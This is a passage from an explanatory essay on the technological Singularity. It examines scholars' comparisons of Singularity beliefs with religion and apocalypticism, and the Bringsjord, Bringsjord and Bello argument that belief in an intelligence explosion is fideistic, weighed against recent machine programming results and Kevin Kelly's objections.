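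So the same activist is religious by Durkheim's definition, a borderline case by the list, and not religious by Tylor's definition, and no further fact about the activist would settle the matter. The anthropologist Melford Spiro, who worked with a definition like Tylor's, concluded that Theravada Buddhism was not a religion and did not mean this as a criticism. In arguments about AI, calling something a religion usually is a criticism, which tempts critics to choose a wide definition and proponents a narrow one. Comparisons with religion are more useful when they name particular features.

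### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religious studies, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for the outlook of a group of popular science books, chiefly two by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. He thinks they share the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, the belief that a corrupt or limited world will soon be replaced by a perfected one. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) takes its ancient examples from texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) restates the similarity as four shared elements.

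| Element | Ancient apocalypticism | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism | Good against evil | Mind against body, machine against biology |
| Alienation | Good people suffer under evil | Minds learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A new world | God's kingdom, free of all evil | A universe of computation |
| Purified bodies | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied, or "uploaded", into machines |

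Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. He and Kurzweil both expected future minds to "resurrect" the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Kurzweil wrote that the universe's dumb matter would turn into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Geraci also stresses that both men treat this future as inevitable. The ancient writers based their certainty on God's plan, while Kurzweil bases his on what he calls the Law of Accelerating Returns, by which evolution and technology speed up because each advance makes the next one easier.

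Predictions of the Singularity resemble ancient apocalyptic writing more closely in their promises than in their dualism. Ancient apocalyptic writers divided the world into the forces of good and the forces of evil, whereas a human limitation such as poor memory is unwelcome but not wicked. Geraci can call both views dualism only because he applies the term to any sharp split between something valued and something despised.

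Geraci also chose the authors who fit his comparison best, and he is open about the exceptions. Kevin Warwick, an engineer, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him that they had never discussed these claims. His survey of robotics enthusiasts found that 30% had read at least one of the books, but that figure doesn't measure how many believed them. The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* ran a special report on the Singularity in 2008, and most of its contributors thought that a computer equal to the brain was centuries away at the earliest. Geraci took the report as a sign of the idea's growing reach, but it is at least as strong a sign that engineers could discuss the idea and reject it.

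Geraci thinks the forecasts matter because they shape public discussion and funding, whether or not they are plausible, and he does not argue that they are false. But he borrows the phrase "authentic fake" from the historian of religions David Chidester, who uses it for fraudulent practices that do authentic religious work, such as creating meaning and community. However, calling the practices fraudulent requires an argument that uploading won't work, which can't be made by comparing texts.

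### The Rapture and the marketplace

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compared Kurzweil with a contemporary, Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* gave American evangelicals a detailed timetable for the end of the world. Lindsey counted from the founding of Israel and wrote that everything could happen "within 40 years or so of 1948". In his account, Christ would take believers up into the sky in the Rapture. Seven years of tribulation would follow, then a thousand years of peace, a last rebellion, and a new heaven and earth made by releasing the atoms of the galaxy and putting them back together.

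Kurzweil also describes a sequence of stages, dividing cosmic history into six epochs and putting the Singularity at the end of the fifth. He predicts that intelligence will then saturate the matter around it, then the whole universe, and may go on to create other universes. He also discusses a speculation by John Smart, an advocate of accelerating change, that advanced civilizations make a new universe and leave this one for it. This reminded Cole-Turner of the Rapture. Cole-Turner found that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the changes will come within a generation and in distinct stages, and that people can know the stages in advance.

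Lindsey and Kurzweil disagree about what causes the transformation they predict. In Lindsey's account, technology only makes things worse, people play almost no part in the outcome, and God rescues the faithful. In Kurzweil's, people build the technology that starts the process, and a god-like intelligence appears only at the end. Cole-Turner thinks this difference is smaller than it looks because superhuman intelligence takes over from people in Kurzweil's account too. But it is the most important difference for testing the two forecasts, because engineers can check whether chips and programs are improving as Kurzweil's forecast requires, while nobody can check on preparations for the Rapture.

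Not all Christians would accept Lindsey as typical. Rick Warren, an evangelical pastor whose *Purpose Driven Life* sold more than 30 million copies, wrote that "speculating on the exact timing of Christ's return is futile". Setting a date is a feature of some apocalyptic movements, not of Christianity or religion in general.

In *Transcending Technology* (2008), Amarnath Amarasingam classified futurology as a new religious movement, citing its charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and notions of salvation. The first two are weak evidence, since psychoanalysis had both, but salvation is more distinctive. Amarasingam thought futurology could be a religion and also be right. He assumed that the future would unfold as futurologists expected, so that he could ask how their movement would compete with older religions for followers. He concluded that it would be a real challenge to them if its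 science worked. Two years later, Geraci cited him in support of a similar verdict on transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits such as ageing through technology.

### Uploading and the resurrection of the dead

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot focuses on the promise of life after death. She uses the term "technological supernaturalism" for the belief that future machines will bring people back as immortal software, and she finds parallels in specific religious doctrines. Paul promised the Corinthians a "spiritual body", and the twelfth-century Jewish philosopher Maimonides taught that God can return the soul to the body for another long life. Kurzweil suggests that superintelligent humans may engineer new universes, a power believers usually attribute to God. The physicist Frank Tipler went furthest, arguing that a final state of the universe, the Omega Point, loves people and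 will therefore make them immortal.

Proudfoot also tests whether the promise makes sense. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern, so whatever reproduces the pattern is that person. Suppose engineers scan someone's brain and run two copies, A and B. If both are the original person, then A and B are the same person as each other. But they could live in different places and never meet, and one could be deleted while the other kept running. If each is therefore only a copy, making just one would not have helped, because the absence of a second copy wouldn't make the first the original person.

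Proudfoot also objects that, even if future minds could resurrect the dead, Tipler and others need a reason to think they would want to. Theologians have long warned against deducing what God must do from human ideas of goodness, and she thinks the same warning applies to minds far above the human level.

In reply, the cybernetics researcher Francis Heylighen agreed that the technological vision is almost wholly parallel to the religious one, but he called her argument about copies "analytic nitpicking". Personal identity is vague, he wrote, and rules such as "if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C" need not apply to it. He considered himself the same man as forty years earlier only because there had been no break in between. Someone rebuilt in software decades after dying would have such a break, and would also lack the original body and surroundings. Heylighen therefore rejected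 digital resurrection but allowed that gradually replacing a living body with electronics might preserve the person.

Both of them are arguing about immortality. If Proudfoot is right, no machine will ever save Kurzweil from death, however intelligent it becomes. That would not affect Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

### Where the likeness comes from

Similar beliefs can share an origin or arise separately from similar needs. Geraci attributes Apocalyptic AI to the Jewish and Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, trees, rocks and manufactured objects have spiritual power, so people can regard a robot as sacred without expecting it to bring eternal life. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed some of the first industrial robots. The engineer Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature,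 though he said no one could be sure they would become conscious. Japan had the same machines without the same apocalyptic hopes, as one would expect if Geraci is right. This is only one comparison, however, and he admits that researchers knew almost nothing about how other traditions, such as those of India, might affect robotics.

Jordan (2006), in *Apologia for Transhumanist Religion*, disagrees about where transhumanist ideas came from. He argues that transhumanists did not inherit them from any one religion, and that transhumanism and religion draw on the same human longings. He gives the example of space travel. Ancient people told stories about visiting the gods in the sky because they had no other way to get there. In the twentieth century, astronauts walked on the moon, which some of those people had worshipped. The fact that the stories came thousands of years before the rockets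 is no reason to doubt that the rockets worked.

Jordan's own essay contains evidence that the two traditions did not develop separately. Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, urged humanity to resurrect the dead by scientific means. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, gave advanced technology a central role in his theology, which included an Omega Point long before Tipler's. Heylighen thought direct influence was obvious, and mentioned that Tipler had first presented his ideas as pure science and later turned out to be a devout Catholic. Some of these hopes therefore have religious precursors, but it is much harder to find one for Good's reasoning about machine design.

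Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism (an early and very optimistic branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong, effective altruism tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and ideas, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the effort to build AGI.

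This makes the Singularity part of an ideology and only secondarily part of a religion, but the biologist Julian Huxley links the two histories. He popularized the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist, and wrote a book called *Religion without Revelation*. He called human life as we know it "a wretched makeshift, rooted in ignorance", and wrote that science could largely overcome its miseries. The scholar Syed Mustafa Ali criticized Geraci's account for leaving out the politics of race and colonialism, and Geraci and Robinson accepted this as a powerful criticism.

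Some of the argument over TESCREAL concerns the disturbing thought experiments that its members discuss. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that academic ethics is full of equally repugnant ones, because philosophers use them to find out where people's intuitions conflict with their principles. That answers the complaint about what members discuss more than the historical claim about where their ideas came from. The historical claim can show why some people want AGI and what they may do with it, but the origins of their ideas don't affect how much each round of AI research yields.

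### "The rapture of the nerds"

The science fiction novelist Ken MacLeod usually gets the credit for the best-known insult, "the Rapture for nerds", which appears in his 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. Doctorow and Charles Stross later took *The Rapture of the Nerds* as the title of a comic novel. The science journalist John Horgan quoted MacLeod's line in 2008, in the *IEEE Spectrum* report, when he called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He objected largely because he wanted engineers to work on poverty, disease and climate change instead of indulging in what he considered escapist fantasies.

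Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, gave a fuller version of the comparison in a 2016 talk about superintelligence. He argued that believers don't start with God but imagine themselves building something with all of God's attributes. It would be all-knowing and all-powerful, and either kind or devilish depending on how carefully they programmed it. In his view, this lets committed atheists have the comforts of faith, along with a feeling of urgency and appeals for money. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has described belief in the Singularity as science expressing itself as religion, the reverse of Scientology.

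Ceglowski's parallel is funny and partly accurate, but the careful sources do not describe an all-powerful machine. Even Kurzweil wrote that the Singularity "does not achieve infinite levels of computation", though he added that the result might look infinite to people today. Most of Ceglowski's talk consisted of ordinary objections that do not depend on the parallel, for example that nobody has defined intelligence well enough for the argument and that being clever is not always enough to get one's way.

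### What proponents have supplied themselves

Kurzweil has used religious language himself. He called the work a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion, and Geraci credits him with being honest about it. Kurzweil also wrote that the Singularity would transform the concepts that give life meaning, "from our business models to the cycle of human life, including death itself". A functional definition of religion requires little more than that. When critics call his forecast religious, however, he answers that it rests on data showing exponential growth in computing.

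The word "singularitarian" also came from the movement. Mark Plus, a member of the extropian circle, coined it in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of a Singularity. Yudkowsky asked him for ownership of the word and changed its meaning to someone who works to bring the Singularity about. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), he described the Singularity as possible and beneficial, and as something its adherents should work towards. He insisted that it was secular and not mystical, yet the preface imagines the planet "a few years before the end", with programmers openly discussing "how to run a Transcendence". Kurzweil later defined a singularitarian more mildly, as someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

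Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to speed up the Singularity. Within eight months he had begun to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making it so. Religions have reformers too, but the comparison with faith does not lead us to expect such a quick change of mind about the central promise, prompted by an argument.

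Some people still call themselves singularitarians. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a proponent says he puts the word on his business card and hopes more people will come to say they share his views. Members of political parties also hope others will adopt their views. A Facebook group called Singularity 2045 came closer to ritual. It planned to send messages about the coming utopia to friends or strangers on the first day of each month, at 20:45 or earlier, on the theory that greater awareness would make the Singularity arrive sooner.

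The plainest case is Way of the Future, a church that the self-driving-car engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the American tax authorities. Its stated purpose was the "realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Its plan to worship something makes it look religious by most definitions, although even here the godhead would be a machine made by people. The church made headlines in 2017 but received little attention afterwards. Critics can fairly cite it to show that the idea can become a religion, but it is weak evidence about people who read the same forecasts and founded companies or wrote papers instead.

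### Mechanisms and religious transhumanists

A common reply to the comparison is that no religion offers a physical mechanism. In their own FAQ, which Jordan quotes, transhumanists grant that transhumanism may serve a few of religion's functions and that it aims at "very long lifespan, unfading bliss, and godlike intelligence". But its supporters seek these things through science and economic development rather than divine intervention. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion at the US National Science Foundation, even suggested that technology would drive out religion by delivering real rewards that religion can only console people for not having.

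The reply is false as a universal claim. Fyodorov wanted to use physical methods, and the Raelians, members of a religion founded in the 1970s, put their hopes in cloning and extraterrestrials. A better reply would be that a forecast with a mechanism can be examined step by step, as Chalmers, Walsh and Thorstad examined the intelligence explosion. That is a good answer to critics who call the belief religious because it involves the supernatural, but not to Durkheim, who thought a community's beliefs could be religious without involving the supernatural.

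The mechanism also covers only part of what believers hope for. AI that improves AI might produce superintelligence. Reading a living brain in enough detail to run it as software is a different engineering problem, and recovering the mind of someone who died a century ago is a third, because the information may no longer exist. Kurzweil presents all three in one book, so readers can easily conclude that evidence for faster chips is also evidence that the dead can be brought back.

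Jordan does not consider the religious label an insult. He compared transhumanism with a list of nine typical features of religion and found that it "little resembles a prototypical religion": it has no prayer, no sacred objects and no morality laid down by a god. The closest thing he found to a ritual was cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that someone will revive them, which at least requires institutions and a community. He still thought transhumanist religions were possible and set out to defend them. Their faith would be an active hope rather than certainty, because nobody needs to work for a guaranteed future. By that standard, the belief in inevitability that Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil is a flaw in their transhumanism as well as in their forecasting.

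Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, is similarly relaxed about the comparison. In *technological singularity as religious* (2011), he responded to a writer who had used a dictionary that defines religion by the superhuman and by faith in interests of supreme importance. Cannon was pleased, because most dictionaries refer to the supernatural, and he usually doesn't qualify as religious under their definitions. He agreed that many people have a blind faith that the Singularity will turn out well, though he did not count Kurzweil among them, and added that secular and religious people share the same fatalism. He objected to the blindness of that faith, which he did not consider a necessary part of religion.

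### The same features in four cases

Six features come up again and again in these comparisons. They fit some people who write about the Singularity far better than others.

| Feature | Kurzweil | Good in 1965 | AI-risk community | Economists' growth models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promised immortality | Yes | No | Some members hope for it | No |
| Fixed date | Yes, 2045 | Loosely, before 2000 | No agreed date | No |
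| Moral dualism | Weak | No | Weak | No |
| Ritual | Very little | No | A little | No |
| Revered leaders | Yes | No | To some extent | No |
| Unfalsifiable | In part | No | In part | No |

Kurzweil's work fits the comparison with religion best, since the scholars built their comparisons around his books, but even his work has little that resembles ritual. The symposium that Geraci and Robinson introduced grew out of a 2018 conference in Bedford, on land that had belonged to the Panacea Society. The society's members followed a prophet whom they believed to be the daughter of God, sent out linen squares that carried her healing breath, and waited for Jesus to join them in the original Garden of Eden, which they located in Bedford. The closest things Kurzweil's readers have to such practices are diet advice and a course at Singularity University.

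It is odd to accuse the same person of setting a date and of being unfalsifiable, because a dated forecast can fail. Lindsey's did when the forty years he counted from 1948 ended in 1988. The charge of unfalsifiability makes more sense if it concerns how believers respond to a failed prediction. Cole-Turner points out that the broader faith can survive while its followers revise the details, as the early Christians did when the general resurrection did not come. Kurzweil's date is still nineteen years away, so nobody can yet say how he or his readers would respond if his prediction failed.

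Good's argument has almost none of the features that critics compare with religion. He did call the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, and his belief that human survival depended on it sounds a little like a belief in salvation. But he was concerned with the survival of the species and promised individuals nothing. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Geraci and Robinson list him among the early sources of Apocalyptic AI and credit Moravec and Kurzweil with giving the movement its direction. That seems fair, and it means the religious elements came after the mechanism Good described and can be separated from it.

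The comparison with religion is harder to judge for the AI-risk community, the people who work to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2017) defines its subject as the belief that technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. This definition covers people who fear the technology as well as those who are hopeful about it, but it would also cover anyone who expected a nuclear war to kill everybody. The community does have admired founders, and some of its members hold a secular celebration at the winter solstice. But the machine they fear, unlike a devil, is usually said to destroy people because they are in the way of some goal, without hating them.

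Critics can fairly object that predictions of an AI disaster are hard to falsify. A year without a disaster does not refute someone who expects one later, and if the disaster came, there might be nobody left to confirm the prediction. Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting earlier signs, such as AI systems beginning to deceive the people who test them. Warnings about asteroids and engineered plagues are also hard to falsify, so this difficulty is weak evidence that a belief is religious.

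Economists' growth models have none of the features that critics compare with religion, even though some predict more extreme growth than Kurzweil does. In the research model behind Ord's formula, capability can become infinite on a definite date. But the model includes no prediction that people will get new bodies and no judgment about whether infinite growth would be good. It also shows which estimate would make the prediction fail.

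## The argument that belief in the Singularity rests on faith

Comparisons with religion mostly concern what people hope for from the Singularity, not whether they have good grounds for expecting it. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, addressed the question of grounds with Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2012), a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues. They concluded that believers in an intelligence explosion are fideists, meaning that they believe in it despite having little or no evidence.

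"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic," by Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello, does not conclude that the Singularity won't happen. The three had friends who believed religious claims without proof or observation, and they declined to call those claims false for that reason. Their conclusion is about people's reasons for expecting a superintelligent machine, so it could stand even if one appeared tomorrow.

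Bringsjord and Bringsjord had been harsher in a 2011 abstract with the same title. There they defined fideism as belief with no evidence, or even because of hard evidence to the contrary. They wrote that belief in the Singularity was either a religious view "of the lowest order" or not worth taking seriously. The 2012 definition applies to more people because it covers belief with "little or no evidence".

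### Weighty, unseen and temporally removed

The argument is about events that Bringsjord and colleagues call "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed". A weighty event would make rational people change their beliefs and behaviour significantly if they knew it was coming. An unseen event involves beings that nobody can yet observe or, if the event is in the distant past, that later generations cannot observe. A temporally removed event is in neither the recent past nor the immediate future. Their examples of temporally removed events include the Resurrection, the First World War, a large part of California falling into the Pacific, and the arrival in 2020 of aliens more intelligent than most living Norwegians.

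They took the miracles in the Christian creeds as their model for the whole class, but were careful to say that the Singularity shares only the structure of those miracles and is not supernatural. They also narrowed it to one prediction, that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive within a century. The argument doesn't depend on uploading or immortality, so it applies to Good as much as to Kurzweil. They considered a century generous, since most published dates were much earlier, but thought Chalmers's "within centuries" too long to be useful.

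### How much evidence a belief needs

To grade evidence, Bringsjord and colleagues borrowed a nine-point scale from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It runs from "certainly false" to "certain", and these are its middle and upper levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Certain | 1 = 1, or "I exist" |
| Evident | There is a cup in front of me, which I can see |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | A defendant is guilty, by the standard of an American murder trial |
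| Probable | The defendant probably did it, which is not enough to convict |
| Counterbalanced | A rational person would not bet either way |

They then defined three views about what a person needs in order to believe in a weighty, unseen and distant event:

- Rationalism requires a logically valid argument whose premises are all at least probable.
- Empiricism requires someone with normal senses to have perceived the being or event directly, though a valid argument may extend what they perceived.
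- Fideism holds that one ought to believe even though every available argument has a premise that is counterbalanced or worse.

Strong rationalism requires premises to be certain, moderate rationalism requires them to be evident, and weak rationalism requires them only to be probable.

Bringsjord and two colleagues said that they accept the strong form, which is an extremely strict standard outside mathematics. Hardly anyone alive can remember the First World War, and nobody can prove from certain premises that it took place, so a strong rationalist who applied the rule consistently would have to stop believing that it did. The charge of fideism is therefore interesting only if belief in the Singularity also fails the weak form, and the three went on to test whether it does.

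### Testing the premises

They took Chalmers's argument as the best available case. It runs from human-level AI to AI that exceeds people, and then to superintelligence. They agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises and asked how well supported the premises are.

They argued that the first premise is not certain, because it can be denied without contradiction. Suppose that human minds can compute things that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of an ordinary computer) can. Mathematicians have described devices that could do this, including an "infinite-time" machine that can finish infinitely many steps and then carry on. Suppose also that both AI and the process by which people build it are limited to what Turing machines can do. Then AI can never reach the human level. These assumptions might all be false, but they are consistent with each other.

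Bringsjord and colleagues used the same possibility to argue that none of the three premises is beyond reasonable doubt. This step is much weaker, because a consistent story in which a defendant is innocent creates reasonable doubt only if there is some reason to believe it. To support the possibility, they referred readers to two earlier works that Bringsjord had co-written.

Michael Anissimov, a futurist, attacked this part of the argument in a reply printed with the chapter. He saw no basis for claiming that human minds exceed Turing machines, since decades of cognitive science suggest that the brain is something like a massively parallel one. He attributed the idea to "human exceptionalism", the feeling that people have something special that no machine could duplicate, and pointed out that science had already corrected similar ideas, such as the belief that humans are separate from the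 animal kingdom.

Anissimov was right that the claim needs support, but he overstated its importance by treating that one paragraph as the substance of the chapter. The objections to calling the premises probable do not depend on the claim. His explanation of why people hold the view is also a guess about their motives, of the kind critics of the Singularity often make about its proponents.

In a companion paper, Bringsjord used the limits of Turing machines to argue that superintelligence was impossible. Chalmers replied that a mouse, an ape, an ordinary person and Einstein could all fall within those limits, and that nothing shows any human is close to the top of the range. If human minds do exceed Turing machines, then, as in his answer to Penrose, engineers might be able to build the same kind of mechanism. An ordinary AI might direct the construction, because it could manipulate physical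 things as well as symbols.

That leaves weak rationalism, which requires only that a believer's premises be probable. Bringsjord and colleagues doubted that the premises were even probable. They dated the start of AI research to Aristotle's work on reasoning and said that two thousand years later, even with hardware far faster than the brain, no machine could solve problems as well as a mediocre novice programmer. They conceded that this "isn't much of an argument".

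They also did not discuss Chalmers's arguments from brain simulation and evolution for his first premise. Those arguments may fail, but a test of how much support the premise has should have considered them. They also restated his premises without the qualifications "before long" and "absent defeaters". Dropping the time limit makes the premises easier to accept, but dropping "absent defeaters" makes them harder to accept, because a war that ended AI research would then count against them.

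### What would make a machine superhuman

Bringsjord and colleagues had a more principled objection to calling the premises probable. Proponents claim to know that a machine more intelligent than people will probably arrive, but to know that, they must know how its intelligence would differ from human intelligence. Bringsjord and colleagues searched the proponents' writings "for even an atom of an account of the difference" and found nothing.

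They rejected the obvious answers in advance. A machine that plays better chess, solves harder logic puzzles or scores higher on intelligence tests might only be fast. They wrote that nobody would be very impressed if aliens landed and played perfect chess by running a known method on better hardware. They expected computers to coordinate every vehicle on the planet before long, but did not think such machines would deserve to be called ultraintelligent. An adequate account would have to identify functions that the superhuman machine can compute and people cannot.

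Vinge replied that his weak kind of superhuman intelligence, a human-like mind running much faster, was already such an account. A machine passes Turing's test if a judge who converses with it in writing cannot tell it from a person. Speeding up a machine that had passed would be as definite a goal as passing the test. Bringsjord and colleagues would say that this is still only greater speed. However, a machine that did a year of a good engineer's work every hour would fit most people's idea of a superhuman engineer.

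The demand also seems mistaken, because people often know that one ability exceeds another without knowing what the difference consists of. A weak chess player can tell that a grandmaster is better by losing to her repeatedly, even with no idea how she chooses her moves. Defining intelligence by the functions a mind can compute would also erase differences that everyone accepts, since an average mathematics student with enough time and paper can carry out any calculation that a great mathematician can.

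Defining superintelligence as the ability to compute functions that people cannot would make the critics' position impossible to refute. If human minds are at least as powerful as Turing machines, no ordinary computer can compute such a function. So no ordinary computer could count as superintelligent, even if it cured every disease and designed its own successor. Critics who call the Singularity unfalsifiable should not accept this definition.

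Critics are right that proponents still need to provide some kind of measure. Anyone who claims that machines are about to surpass people should be able to say at what and by how much.

### Other ways to support a forecast

Bringsjord and colleagues argued that belief in the Singularity is neither rationalist nor empiricist, and so must be fideist. This conclusion follows only if there are no other options. They defined fideism as the view that one *ought* to believe without good evidence, and their main example, Kierkegaard, recommended embracing outright contradictions. Chalmers, however, offered evidence for each of his premises. If his evidence is poor, he has misjudged its strength, but he has not claimed that he doesn't need any.

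The definition also applies only if *every* argument for the event fails, and they examined just one. In the introduction to the same volume, Eden and colleagues describe another, the Argument from Acceleration, which holds that technological progress has been speeding up for a long time and that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several more decades. This argument is inductive, meaning that it reasons from observed cases to new ones, so it is not a proof.

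Ordinary engineering forecasts have the same form. Suppose a power company predicts that solar panels will cost half as much in ten years. No one can observe the future price, so the forecast, like every forecast, fails the empiricist test. The company could make its argument logically valid by adding the premise that prices will keep falling at the usual rate. The argument would then qualify as weak rationalism only if the new premise is probable, and the evidence for that is the record of past prices. The three definitions do not explain how a past record makes anything probable, although nearly all of the disagreement about such a forecast would be about that.

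Bringsjord and colleagues could answer that their rules apply only to momentous events, and that solar panels are not momentous. But major earthquakes are momentous, and seismologists forecast them without proof that one will come in a given period. They estimate the chance from past earthquakes and the strain building up in the rock. A city would be foolish to wait for proof or an earthquake before strengthening its buildings.

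Vinge made a similar point about planning. Pure rationalism, he wrote, is not much use outside mathematics. Science ideally combines reasoning with observations and experiments chosen to disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible. People planning for future technology can seldom do this, so they should consider several scenarios and watch for symptoms and benchmarks that would favour one over another. Vinge didn't mind that some of those involved may be "somewhat fideistic", because if entrepreneurs had no such faith there would be fewer inventions as well as fewer failures.

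This standard is more sensible, but it requires proponents to name the benchmarks before the results come in and to lower their confidence when a result contradicts their prediction. The faith that Vinge tolerates is also easier to accept in someone risking her own savings on an invention than in someone advising a government.

### Why "probable" is not enough

In one respect the framework is too generous to proponents. Weak rationalism asks only that each premise be probable, but a chain of probable steps can lead to an improbable conclusion. Suppose that the chance of human-level AI is 0.6. Suppose also that, if it arrives, the chance of AI that exceeds people is 0.6, and that the chance of going on from there to superintelligence is again 0.6. The chance of superintelligence is then

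$$0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.216$$

or about 22%. Every premise is more likely true than false, yet someone who accepted these numbers should expect the conclusion to be false.

| Chance of each step | Chance of all three |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 |

The argument for superintelligence needs all three premises to hold, so each must have a probability of nearly 0.8 for superintelligence to be as likely as not. Proponents therefore need to do more than show that each premise is plausible.

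The framework also fails to account for how evidence can accumulate. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20% chance and then finds three independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Any one of them alone would raise the chance only to 33%, leaving the claim improbable, but together they raise it to 67%. Grading each argument separately would class this person as a fideist, although the belief is reasonable.

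Many proponents only assign the Singularity a probability, so the charge of believing without evidence does not apply to them, although one can still ask where they got the number. Someone who puts the chance at 22% thinks it probably won't happen but may still want to prepare for it. Chalmers argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would be reason enough for at least a hundred people to think hard about it now.

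### The machine that could not write a program

Bringsjord and colleagues offered one piece of evidence that others could check. They wrote that in 2012 no machine could take a standard mathematical description of an arbitrary function on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) and produce a program that computes it. They said machines failed even on functions as simple as those in introductory programming classes. Vinge replied, "Tell me more!", because this sounded to him like something the software of 2012 could already do about as well as people.

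A fair test can't require programs for literally "an arbitrary function", because mathematicians can describe functions that no program computes, such as the one that gives 1 if a numbered program eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever. Human programmers fail on those too. A fair test would use classroom problems, and for those the claim no longer holds. Language models now routinely turn a description such as "the number of primes no greater than *n*" into a working program.

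They can also solve much harder problems. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, teams of three students had five hours to solve twelve problems, and the best team solved eleven. OpenAI reported that its models had solved all twelve within the same time limit, and Google DeepMind reported that a version of its Gemini model had solved ten. The judges accept a solution if it gives the right outputs quickly enough on their test cases. This doesn't prove that the program is correct, but the same rule applies to the students.

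Not everyone thinks this settles the question of automatic programming. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, calls it unreasonable to expect ChatGPT and similar software to provide a general tool for producing programs. A general tool would have to work reliably for all sorts of specifications, and models that win contests still make mistakes. Bringsjord and colleagues had set a much lower standard, the level of a mediocre novice.

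This result should affect how people judge the first premise. In the 2011 abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that directly perceived facts count against the Singularity, such as the fact that a sharp toddler could outdo any machine at conversation. If machines' failure to talk or write programs was evidence against human-level AI, their success must be evidence for it. Anyone who counted the failures and now dismisses the successes as trivial is applying a double standard. Vinge had already complained that people call milestones trivial only after machines have reached them. Their success makes human-level AI more likely, but it does not show that each generation of machines would improve greatly on the last.

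Progress in AI since 2012 does not show that believers at the time had good reasons, because a person can guess correctly without them. Bringsjord and colleagues distinguished between the truth of a belief and the grounds for it, which protects their argument from this objection. The same distinction limits what they can claim today. Someone who in 2026 expects human-level AI after watching machines write software has grounds that nobody had in 2012, so a verdict on the earlier believers does not automatically apply to that person.

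Bringsjord seems to have remained sceptical for at least another decade. A publication list from his laboratory, RAIR Lab (2022), includes a 2017 chapter called "The Singularity Business", on the economics of a world full of AI, and a 2022 paper whose title describes a system "in Search of AGI". In June 2022 the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport drafted *Will AI Succeed?*, the "yes" side of a planned debate book, and named Bringsjord as the author of the "no" side (Rapaport, 2022). Both documents predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they can't show what Bringsjord thought of machines that write programs on request.

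### Kelly's five assumptions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, reached a similar conclusion without using a theory of knowledge. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argued that the expectation of superhuman AI depends on five assumptions unsupported by evidence, and is therefore "more akin to a religious belief". He countered each assumption with a claim of his own. However, an intelligence explosion does not require all five assumptions to be true.

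| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim | Does an intelligence explosion need the assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | No, the growth could start later |
| AI will have a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Humans don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either | No, skill at AI research might be enough |
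| Human intelligence can run on silicon | Cost will limit the imitation of human thought | No, the machine need not think as people do |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite | No, the limit only has to be far above the human level |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | In part, since it must at least be able to build better AI |

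Kelly's best example for the first counterclaim is the squirrel, which can remember where it put several thousand acorns. Nobody can rank a squirrel, a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, which is a good reason to distrust graphs that show intelligence as a single rising line. But Chalmers's answer to Marcus's version of the objection still applies, since skill at building better machines would be enough for a Singularity, even if other abilities didn't improve.

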